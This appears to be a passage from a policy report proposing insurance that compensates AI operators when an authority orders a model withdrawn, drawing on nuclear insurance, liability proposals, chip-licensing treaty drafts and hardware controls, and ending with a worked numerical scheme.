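NEIL also sells Accidental Outage Coverage, which reimburses an owner's costs when a plant stops unexpectedly. This is the nuclear industry's nearest equivalent to withdrawal insurance because it covers the owner's own loss. Payments begin after a waiting period, though Entergy's report doesn't give its length. NEIL then pays the full weekly amount for 52 weeks. After nuclear damage, it pays 80% of that amount for up to 110 more weeks, which brings the maximum claim to the equivalent of 140 full weekly payments.

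The cover applies only if the outage results from property damage that NEIL insures. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed an undamaged reactor because its safety calculations were wrong, the owner would apparently receive nothing. Withdrawing an AI model resembles this uninsured case, since a dangerous model can run on undamaged hardware.

An accident at Entergy's Arkansas Nuclear One plant shows the difference between the cost of damage and the cost of regulation. In 2013 lifting equipment collapsed, killing a worker and shutting down one reactor. The direct costs were about $95 million, of which NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, paid $50 million. The regulator later placed the plant under much closer supervision, and Entergy spent about $104 million from 2015 to 2017 on preparing for inspections and improving the plant. Entergy's report mentions no insurance payment towards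 these later costs.

NEIL has paid much more when equipment failed. The owners of San Onofre in California claimed under both their property and outage policies after new steam generators broke down. The plant closed for good in June 2013, and NEIL had not yet decided on the claims in March 2014 (Sempra Energy, *Form 8-K*, 2014). The owners reached a $400 million settlement in 2015 (World Nuclear News, *$400 million insurance settlement for San Onofre outages*). The claims arose from broken equipment, so they don't show that NEIL would pay for an order alone.

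San Onofre's owners could also pass costs on to their customers. Under a settlement proposed in 2014, San Diego Gas & Electric, a minority owner, would have charged customers for replacement electricity and given them 82.5% of its insurance money, after costs. An AI operator can't bill customers for a model they can't use. It therefore has more reason to resist a shutdown than a regulated utility does, so the utilities' behaviour is a poor guide to what AI operators would do.

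One nuclear rule does suit withdrawal insurance well. After an accident, owners must spend their property insurance money first on stabilising the reactor and then on decontamination. They or their creditors can receive what remains only once the regulator approves. The return-of-hardware condition similarly puts safety before payment.

### Trout's two proposals for AI

Cristian Trout adapted the nuclear system to AI in two papers in 2024. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* deals with disasters that private insurers could still cover. Trout proposes making developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap the developer's total liability. Trout argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what the developer could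 pay, because bankruptcy already limits what victims can recover.

Developers would have to insure this liability. One reason is the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win. If five developers disagree about how dangerous a new model is, the one with the lowest estimate will probably spend the least on precautions and release first. An insurance premium would be based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of that developer's. The same argument applies to withdrawal insurance, because a developer may be just as optimistic about avoiding a withdrawal order.

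Private insurers can't cover the largest disasters. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity, a promise that the state will pay. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and on the estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1%, for example, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million.

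Trout wants to avoid a mistake in the nuclear system, where the government once set indemnity fees in proportion to a reactor's maximum power, so owners couldn't lower their fees by running their plants more safely. A risk-based fee would reward safety even when the possible disaster is so large that no government could compensate the victims, though in that case it would work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

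### How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores experts

To set such a fee, the government needs honest estimates of risks that nobody can check in time. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

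information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. In an invented example, 100 experts say whether a planned model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average they predict that 20% will say yes and 80% no, but 30% say yes. Each yes scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

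Experts have a reason to be honest because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose an expert who is worried about the model expects 35% of the group to say yes, but knows the average prediction will be about 20%. This expert expects to score 0.56 for a yes and −0.21 for a no. A colleague who isn't worried expects only 15% to say yes, and so expects to score −0.29 for a yes and 0.06 for a no. Both expect a higher score if they answer truthfully, provided they believe most of the others will too.

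Developers have a stronger reason to lie because they pay the fee. If a point is worth $10,000, a worried developer that answers no expects to lose about $7,700. If that answer would cut its fee by $1 million, the government would have to pay about $1.3 million per point to keep it honest. Trout's cheaper solution is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the danger, so independent experts should greatly outnumber developers. Trout would also fine developers that collude. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

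Withdrawal insurance has less need for such an elaborate method, because anyone can see whether an authority has ordered a withdrawal. An insurer could pay forecasters according to their accuracy. It should ask them to predict which faults independent testers will find in the next few months, rather than which withdrawals authorities will order, to avoid rewarding political influence.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds money until a project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research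 that many developers find useful. However, a developer could secretly split its $4 million among four contributors to get the $12 million for its project, so the government would have to police fraud.

The same fund could reduce withdrawal insurance claims by paying for research that makes faults easier to repair, which would shorten withdrawals. An operator would contribute more willingly if its rivals and the government shared the cost.

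### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, turns these ideas into a two-step test. The first step is to look for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance. One is that they may be too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Trout finds several others in AI, including the race for customers, overconfident founders and safety research that rivals can copy for free. The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct these problems enough to outweigh moral hazard.

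The evidence suggests that insurers reduce harm mainly where losses are large and rare. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm. Insurers can also price some rare risks well. A 1981 study calculated from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas an earlier government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. But insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Covid-19 lockdowns.

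Trout therefore prefers a narrow, deep mandate. Only the few leading developers would have to buy cover, which would apply only to named catastrophes and have limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. They couldn't use captive insurers. A broad, shallow mandate would make many companies buy about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Insurers would then compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims, and few would invest in preventing a catastrophe.

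Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. Governments could then encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a compulsory joint insurer if they refuse. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from such a mandate.

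At those prices, $243 million of withdrawal cover would cost the hypothetical operator between $15 million and $24 million a year, three to five times the expected annual payout of $4.9 million. A mutual would be cheaper because it returns its surplus to members.

Withdrawal insurance does poorly on the first step of Trout's test, because an operator already bears the loss of its own income. Insurance could still correct an operator's overconfidence, but this benefit is much smaller. The test doesn't measure whether the scheme achieves its main purpose of reducing resistance to withdrawal orders.

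The preference for a narrow mandate does apply to AI. A rule that covers every holder of a hardware licence would include cloud companies and research centres that run no dangerous model. Their premiums would bring in money, but insurers would have to divide their attention among many customers with little to inspect. It would be better to limit the requirement to companies that operate the most capable models.

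### Shared liability and catastrophe bonds

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies shared payment to AI more directly. If a company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading AI companies would have to pay the rest. For example, if the damage were $100 billion and the company responsible could pay $40 billion, a competitor with a 10% share of the remaining $60 billion would owe $6 billion. Reactor owners pay equal amounts per reactor, but Friedman would give riskier AI companies larger shares, estimating risk from measures such as computing power and revenue.

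Friedman expects companies to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on audits and forming mutuals. Competition law might restrict this cooperation, so he suggests an explicit exemption. To limit moral hazard, he would normally make the other companies pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. He also considers earlier payments, which the responsible company might have to pay back over time.

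Both safeguards would defeat the purpose of withdrawal insurance. An operator that had to go bankrupt before receiving any help would fight a withdrawal order as hard as an uninsured one, and a payout that it had to repay would be only a loan.

The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposed for extreme AI risks would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put money into a fund and receive interest, and the fund pays for the damage if a disaster covered by the bond happens. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond matures. The money is there from the start, so victims don't depend on other AI companies being able to pay.

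A withdrawal bond would work in the same way, but a withdrawal order would trigger payment. An order is easier to verify than a claim that AI caused a disaster, and the bond could pay even if one fault took every operator's model offline. If investors demanded interest 6 percentage points above the safe rate to accept a 2% yearly risk, $243 million of cover would cost about $15 million a year.

But the bondholders would lose money whenever the authority ordered a withdrawal. A hedge fund that owned most of the bond would have a strong reason to lobby against withdrawals, though small investors would have little. Officials and the operator's staff could also profit by trading before an order became public. The treaty authority would need to limit how much of a bond one investor could hold and ban anyone with inside knowledge from trading it.

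### Would peers press for more withdrawals or fewer?

When companies share liability for accidents, they have a reason to support early action by a regulator against a dangerous competitor, because preventing an accident saves them money. A pool that pays for withdrawals weakens that reason, because its members lose money when the regulator orders the withdrawal of a faulty model already in use. They still have a reason to inspect one another's models before release, since they all benefit if everyone builds safer ones.

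A simple calculation, constructed for illustration, shows when a pool that covered both kinds of loss would favour a withdrawal. Let *q* be the chance that the faulty model causes an accident if it stays in service, *D* the amount the pool would pay for that accident and *W* the amount it would pay for the withdrawal. The members save money through a withdrawal if

*qD* > *W*

If *W* is $243 million and accident payments are limited to $2 billion, members would favour a withdrawal only if the chance of an accident were above 12%. With a limit of $16.3 billion, as in the nuclear system, they would favour it if the chance were above 1.5%. If the pool covered only withdrawals, *D* would be zero and a withdrawal order would always cost the members money.

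Even a high limit leaves a gap between the pool's interests and the public's. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but a pool with a $16.3 billion limit would expect to pay only $163 million. Its members would save money by leaving the model in service.

Competition could lead one member of a pool to exaggerate a fault in another member's model. If a quarter of the withdrawn model's $300 million income moved to its closest rival, and the rival kept 40% of that as profit, the rival would gain $30 million. After paying its $12 million share of the claim, it would still be $18 million better off, even if the fault were trivial. Most other members would only lose money, so they might play the fault down. Reactor owners have less of this problem because utilities have traditionally served separate areas.

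Members may also worry that an order against one model could become a precedent for orders against their own, because AI developers use similar training methods. But a serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. INPO's intervention against the utility's managers suggests that fear of such a backlash can make companies act against one of their own. Replacing managers is different from closing a plant, though, so the intervention is weak evidence that AI companies would ask for a competitor's model to be withdrawn.

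A mutual could also make lobbying easier, because members could coordinate a campaign against an order through the organisation they use to coordinate inspections. With only $12 million at stake, no member would lobby alone. But the 19 members whose models are still in service have about $231 million at stake in total, which in the earlier lobbying model is enough to justify spending $31 million on a joint campaign.

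Trout identifies a related risk in liability insurance. Where companies are liable only if they fall below normal industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry may oppose higher standards, because these would make more of its customers liable. Trout's solution is to hold companies liable regardless of fault. Withdrawal insurance has no such solution, because the number of models withdrawn always depends on the regulator's standard, and a mutual would save money by keeping that standard low.

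One way to reduce this conflict is to charge members when independent testers confirm a serious fault, whether or not an order follows. If the authority leaves the model in service, the money stays in the pool's reserves. Members couldn't avoid paying by defeating the order, although they would still gain from the larger reserves and might try to influence the testers instead. The pool's inspectors should also have to send all their warnings to the authority, whereas INPO passed on its warnings only in exceptional cases.

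## Licensed AI chips and the return of hardware

Withdrawal insurance relies on control over AI chips. A company would need cover before it could get a licence for the chips, and it would have to give them up before the insurer paid. No treaty yet controls who may hold AI chips, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has published a draft treaty detailed enough to show how such a licence might work. The draft would put most of the world's AI chips on a register, but it does not provide for insurance or give chip owners a right to payment.

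### What MIRI's draft would control

The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) limits how much computation a company can use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic.

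| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models, so the draft mainly bans building new ones rather than requiring companies to withdraw old ones.

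An operator could still lose income under Article VII. If the treaty's technical body can't verify that nobody is using a group of chips for banned training, the owner must power them off. This is the draft's nearest equivalent to a withdrawal order. It would be hard to insure because the cause would be a weakness in the inspectors' methods rather than a fault in a model, so every data centre that relied on the same method might have to shut down at once.

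The rules on chips apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 100,000 would need less than three hours, so occasional inspections of a large data centre would not reliably catch a training run of that size.

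States would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into monitored facilities and register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until the technical body certified its destruction. The deadline looks optimistic, since the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to the draft's appendix.

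An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would govern by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the thresholds, but either country could veto its decisions. An operator that wanted to stop a decision would therefore need to persuade only one government.

If the council found that a state had broken the agreement, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. A state that left the agreement would have to remove its covered chips from its territory or permanently disable them.

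### Does the draft compensate chip owners?

None of the 15 articles requires anyone to compensate chip owners or operators for moving chips, powering them off, surrendering them or abandoning a training run. The council's members would fund the treaty's regular budget, but the draft sets up no compensation fund. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

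Only the material around the articles mentions compensation. The notes on Article V suggest that the US government could centralise chips under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets it seize private property for public purposes "so long as it pays appropriate compensation". An appendix adds that governments "may offer compensation" to owners who bring their chips in. A government could buy the chips or let the owners keep them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them.

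These are options for national governments, not duties under the treaty. Scher and colleagues rate such payments as very useful for bringing in clusters of about 16 to 100 chips, but give them no role for clusters of 10,000 or more. The payments are meant to bring in small owners, who are hard to find, rather than to reduce resistance from large operators.

Most owners would keep legal title to their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. A closely related draft from If Anyone Builds It considers this acceptable because cloud customers already work that way. But an owner who keeps a chip and may not use it profitably has a weaker claim to compensation than one whose chip the government has seized.

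### A treaty that would allow more development

Under the conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as audits found no unacceptable risk. Government safety institutes would set the threshold, which the treaty does not specify. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Auditors would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during development and could require a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level.

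Insurance suits this conditional treaty better than MIRI's fixed ban. Under the ban, a company planning a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would know from the first day that it can't go ahead, and no insurer covers a loss that is certain. Under the conditional treaty, a developer might spend $500 million on a model that passes three audits and fails the fourth, a risk that developers could pool. However, the model would not yet have earned anything, so the policy would have to cover wasted training costs as well as lost income.

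### Insurance as a condition of a chip licence

One of the proposals in the same review would require a licence for large training runs and have cloud companies turn away developers without one. An insurance duty could use a similar checkpoint. Neither treaty includes such a duty, so the procedure below is a construction:

1. The company buys a policy, and the insurer sends the treaty authority a certificate with the amount of cover, the end date and the chips' serial numbers.
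2. The authority checks that the insurer can pay, then issues the licence.
3. The manufacturer may deliver the chips, or the data centre may switch them on, only once the licence is on the register.
4. The insurer must notify the authority before it cancels the policy or lets it expire.
5. The licence lapses if the company has not found new cover by the end of the notice period.

Shipping already works in much the same way. Under the Bunkers Convention, a 2001 treaty on pollution from ships' fuel, ships of more than 1,000 gross tonnage must be insured. The insurer confirms the cover, a government issues a certificate, and member states must make sure that any such ship entering or leaving their ports is insured, wherever it is registered. An insurer that cancels early generally stays liable for three months after it notifies the authorities. The convention requires liability insurance, so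 it is a precedent only for the checks.

A chip licence would need renewal at fixed dates, because chips arrive once and may run for years, whereas officials can check a ship's insurance each time it returns to port. The authority should also confirm each policy with the insurer directly, because some tankers that evade oil sanctions have carried forged certificates.

If an insurer covering five of the 20 operators in the earlier example went bankrupt, a strict lapse rule would force a quarter of the industry to shut down, even though nothing was wrong with those operators' models. The authority could prevent this by selling temporary cover, priced high enough that operators would soon look for a private policy.

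An insurer might also cancel a policy as soon as it hears that a regulator is investigating a model. The cancelled policy should therefore still pay for any fault reported before the notice period ends, even if the withdrawal order comes later.

An AI operator may rent a data centre from a cloud company, so the company that would lose income from a withdrawal is often different from the one that holds the chips. Making the cloud company insure its own losses would do little to change the operator's behaviour. Instead, the cloud company's licence could forbid it to rent large numbers of chips to any operator that lacks withdrawal insurance.

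### Technical enforcement in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips. The ones that matter most for a licence are at very different stages:

| Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections, export controls, refusal of cloud access | Usable now |
| A chip registry, location checks by software | Need engineering but no basic research |
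| Chips that slow down or stop without a valid licence | Need research |
| Training that can start only with several governments' digital approval | Speculative, with no prototype |

A chip with a built-in licence would check for a digital signature from the authority. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip would fall to 1% of normal performance when the licence expired. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker couldn't disable the system at a single point. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

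Either design would make the insurance duty easy to enforce, because the authority could stop renewing the signature when cover lapsed. But Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough new chips are in use.

Location checks are closer to ready. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. It puts the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Smugglers could cheat by taking over a server or using unusually fast network links, and the method can't find an unplugged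 chip.

The US Congress may soon require something of this kind through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

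The main industry association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could do it.

The Chip Security Act is part of negotiations over the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department would have a year to act and could choose periodic audits over location signals. Owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The act is about finding smuggled chips, so it would not give a treaty authority a way to switch off licensed ones.

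*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for location checks that are always on, so that a chip stops working if it can't prove where it is. It also recommends keeping chips in a small number of large data centres and giving small buyers remote access. This concentration would help a treaty authority even before better chips arrive, because inspectors can watch a few large sites much more easily than thousands of small ones.

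### Surrender, sealing or reassignment

An operator could meet the return-of-hardware condition by shipping its chips to the authority, letting inspectors seal them in place, or putting them to a use the authority approves.

Shipping the chips gives the strongest guarantee but takes time, and the operator can't easily get them back if the order proves temporary. It also creates an opportunity for fraud. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set out non-working replicas of servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. An insurer about to pay $243 million should therefore require inspectors to switch on the returned chips and check the cryptographic identity built into each one.

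Sealing is quicker and suits temporary withdrawals. To check that sealed chips are still in place, the authority could borrow Avellar and Grunewald's idea of ordering owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. This would not disrupt data centres much, because technicians already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips.

Reassignment wastes the least, since the chips keep earning money, but it is the hardest to verify. Some controls in MIRI's draft could stop chips from training new models. Slow cables between chips, for example, make large-scale training impractical but still let the chips run an existing model, such as the withdrawn one. Inspectors would therefore have to tell whether the chips were running that model or a permitted one. Renting the chips to an unconnected company that has no copy of the withdrawn model would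 be safer.

The condition can also increase resistance. Suppose the hypothetical operator has to surrender chips worth $125 million and the policy pays nothing for them. Its stake rises from $57 million to $182 million, and its lobbying spending in the earlier model rises from less than $3 million to $26 million. The policy therefore has to pay for surrendered chips as well as lost income.

### Valuing chips that belong to someone else

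AI chips lose value quickly, and their estimated value depends heavily on the depreciation period chosen. Suppose the operator bought 10,000 chips for $31,250 each, the price implied by MIRI's figure for H100s, and surrenders them after three years. If the chips lose value evenly over five years, they are worth $125 million at surrender. The figure is $78 million if they lose value over four years and $156 million over six.

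Although market prices would be more accurate in normal times, a large withdrawal could put so many chips up for sale that prices collapsed, and a chip that nobody has permission to run is worth very little. The authority could publish a table of values by chip model and age before any order, much as the US government does for hens. It would need to update the table often, because an outdated table would overvalue ageing chips and their operators might then welcome a withdrawal.

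The policy must also avoid paying twice for the same loss. Six months of lost-income payments already cover what the chips would have earned in that time, so for a permanent withdrawal the insurer should pay only what the chips would be worth at the end of the six months. On the five-year schedule that is $94 million, rather than the $125 million they were worth at withdrawal. The recovered chips could offset part of the insurer's cost.

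If a cloud company owns the chips, the operator can't hand them over. The cloud company has usually done nothing wrong and can rent them to someone else. The operator should therefore meet the condition once inspectors confirm that it has ended its rental and deleted its data. The operator could still rent chips elsewhere under another company's name, so cloud providers would need to check who their large customers are.

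Returning chips is also a problem when they are security for a loan. In 2023, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as security. A lender can take the chips if the borrower stops paying, so it would object if the borrower gave them to a treaty authority. The solution is to give the lender first claim on the insurance payout, as mortgage lenders have with home insurance.

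If the operator in the example owed $80 million, the lender would receive that amount from the $94 million and the operator would get the remaining $14 million. If it owed $110 million, it would still owe $16 million and have no chips left to earn the money. Lenders should have to accept these terms before the authority issues a licence, because otherwise a single lender could delay a withdrawal. Sealing the chips in place would avoid a change of ownership, but the lender's security would keep losing value.

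### Nuclear fuel supplied on condition of return

Governments have long supplied nuclear fuel on condition that they get it back. Russia agreed to fuel Iran's Bushehr power station only if Iran returned the spent fuel, which contains plutonium that could be used in weapons. From 1996 the United States took back spent fuel of American origin from research reactors abroad. It charged rich countries and covered the cost for poorer ones.

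The condition was easy to accept because spent fuel is expensive to store and most users are glad to be rid of it. AI chips are valuable for as long as they work, so a better comparison is the civil nuclear agreement that the United States and India signed in 2008. Under that agreement, if cooperation ends, the supplier can demand its material and equipment back, but it must promptly pay fair market value and the costs of removal. Governments have therefore already accepted a treaty that combines a right of return with a duty to pay.

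Leasing would make a return even simpler. Until 1964 the US government owned the enriched uranium in American civilian reactors and leased it to the companies that ran them. If a treaty authority leased chips in the same way, it could recall them without valuing them or negotiating with lenders. But it would first have to buy the chips, which would cost far more than an insurance fund.

### Copied models and shared clusters

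Returning the chips doesn't remove copies of a model's weights, which are a computer file. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but copies of a file can't be accounted for this way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring could run it.

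Such a cluster could serve only a few users, so returning the hardware would still prevent an operator from quietly restarting its business. It would do much less to stop a criminal who needs only one copy of the model.

A withdrawal policy therefore needs separate rules for the weights. The operator could list every copy, including those held by cloud companies, put one in secure storage, and delete the rest. This resembles the "full securing" that Anthropic proposed to California's legislators. A single authority with copies of the most dangerous models would be an obvious target for spies, so it should encrypt them and divide the key among several governments.

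The insurer could hold back a fifth of its payment, about $49 million in the example, for a year and keep it if the operator had hidden a copy. It should still pay if thieves had stolen a copy despite reasonable security. None of this would work for a model whose weights the operator has published. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using such models, so an insurer would probably exclude them.

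One cluster may also run many models. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it kept its older models in service. If it had needed to surrender all its chips to make a claim, it would have had to switch off the older models too, and would have lost far more than it was claiming for.

The operator should therefore return chips in proportion to the withdrawn model's share of computing time. If the model accounted for 30% of the computing time on a cluster of 10,000 chips, the operator would give up 3,000. The authority should average the share over the previous three months, so that the operator couldn't reduce it by moving work around just before an order. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, but those records don't necessarily show which model was running. Inspectors would have to compare them with the operator's own logs and rerun a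 sample of the work to check that the logs were accurate.

Customers who lose one model often switch to another from the same company, and that model then needs more chips. The authority could let the operator keep some of the 3,000 chips to serve these customers, and some to retrain the faulty model under inspection. The insurer should then reduce its payment by the income the operator still earns from customers who switched.

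## A complete scheme with numbers

In the four main cases of ordered withdrawals, companies obeyed once the order was binding. Anthropic switched off its models the same day, airlines stopped flying the 737 MAX, farmers gave up their flocks and Germany's reactors closed. Companies mostly resisted before the order, while they could still change the decision, or argued about money afterwards. Withdrawal insurance is therefore most useful before an order.

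| Case | Trigger | Payer | Share of loss covered | Condition for payment | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control order | Nobody | None | – | Anthropic obeyed, disputed the order and sent staff to Washington |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Grounding order | Private insurers | About 3% | An accident before the order | The chief executive phoned the president before the US order |
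| US bird flu | Infection and order to kill the flock | Taxpayers | Value of living birds, but no lost sales | Precautions against disease, with inspections for some farms | Little on record, though nobody can count hidden outbreaks |
| German reactors | Act of parliament | Taxpayers | About 13% of the sum the industry had discussed | Dropping all lawsuits | Ten years of disputes over money |

The share of the loss covered doesn't explain these differences. Anthropic had no promise of compensation and obeyed at once, while Boeing had some cover and its chief executive still called the president. Farmers seem the most cooperative, but their infected birds would soon have died anyway. The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of compensation.

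Poultry compensation and aviation insurance offer useful features for designing a policy. Poultry farmers know the payment rates in advance and are paid within weeks, which avoids a dispute like Germany's. Aviation insurers can cover a voluntary stop if an official order follows, so a manufacturer doesn't lose cover by acting early. The June 2026 order was a partial restriction that led to a full shutdown, so a policy should also cover partial restrictions that have this effect. The scheme below combines these features. It is an illustration, and all its amounts, probabilities and deadlines are invented.

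### What each operator pays and receives

Ten operators each insure one model for $2,000 million: $1,500 million for future income and $500 million for chips. Each model has a 3% chance of permanent withdrawal each year. The operators insure through a common fund, and private insurers can take a share of the fund's risk in return for a share of the premiums.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Insured value | 2,000 |
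| Deductible | 200 |
| Coinsurance, 10% of the other 1,800 | 180 |
| Retained loss | 380 |
| Claim | 1,620 |
| Expected claim per year, 3% of 1,620 | 48.6 |
| Yearly premium with 30% loading | 63.2 |
| Value of returned chips | 500 |
| Net claim | 1,120 |

The operator receives $1,620 million in cash and hands over its chips. The fund can lease or sell the chips to another licence holder, which reduces the fund's cost without reducing the operator's payment.

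The premium is 3.9% of the maximum payment. At the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout for AI liability cover, it would be $97 million to $162 million. A loading of 30% is plausible only if the fund makes no profit and governments guarantee its largest losses. The fund has some margin because the premium calculation leaves out the returned chips. Net claims should average $336 million a year for all ten operators, compared with premiums of $632 million.

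### How large should the deductible be?

In the earlier lobbying model, an uninsured operator with $2,000 million at stake would spend $74 million to prevent a withdrawal. The example policy lowers this only to $41 million, because the operator would still bear a large loss. The table compares this policy with more generous ones, and the last column gives the increase in serious faults that would cancel the public's benefit from less lobbying.

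| Deductible and coinsurance | Retained loss ($ million) | Yearly premium ($ million) | Lobbying ($ million) | Increase in faults that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million and 10% | 380 | 63 | 41 | 4.5% |
| $100 million and 5% | 195 | 70 | 27 | 10% |
| $50 million and none | 50 | 76 | 0 | 65% |

The example policy is thus a poor compromise. If insured operators became even 5% more careless, the public would be worse off than without the scheme. But the most generous policy also removes most of the financial reason for care. When the regulator finds a serious fault, the average cost to the operator, including lobbying, is $94 million without insurance, $61 million under the example policy and $20 million with a $50 million deductible.

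Charging the operator for confirmed faults, as suggested earlier for a mutual, could solve much of this problem. Suppose the deductible is $50 million, and the operator also pays $74 million for each serious fault that independent testers confirm. A fault again costs the operator $94 million on average, but defeating the order no longer saves enough to justify lobbying. The operator would have a new reason to influence the testers, but with much less money at stake than before.

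These results leave out losses that no policy covers. If the operator also expected to lose market position worth $1,000 million, the example policy would reduce its lobbying spending only from $82 million to $66 million.

### When one fault removes four models

Insurance regulators typically require enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains. If the ten withdrawals were independent, the scheme would need enough capital to cover two in the same year, with net claims of $2,240 million. The chance of three or more would be about 0.3%.

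Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one fault forces four models to be withdrawn, while each operator's total risk stays at 3%. The premium is unchanged, but the 1-in-200-year loss becomes four models, or $4,480 million. The fund then needs $3,848 million beyond one year's premiums, compared with $1,608 million if withdrawals were independent.

Shared faults are plausible because many AI products depend on a few underlying models. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this concentration as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

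Premiums alone would build the reserve too slowly. Even with no running costs, the fund would save an average of $296 million a year and need 13 years to reach $3,848 million. Each operator therefore pays $100 million into the reserve when it first receives a hardware licence. After a large loss, the fund can also charge every operator up to $50 million a year for five years.

| Source of money | Amount ($ million) | Still to pay ($ million) |
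|---|---|---|
| Net claims for four models | – | 4,480 |
| One year's premiums | 632 | 3,848 |
| Prepaid reserve | 1,000 | 2,848 |
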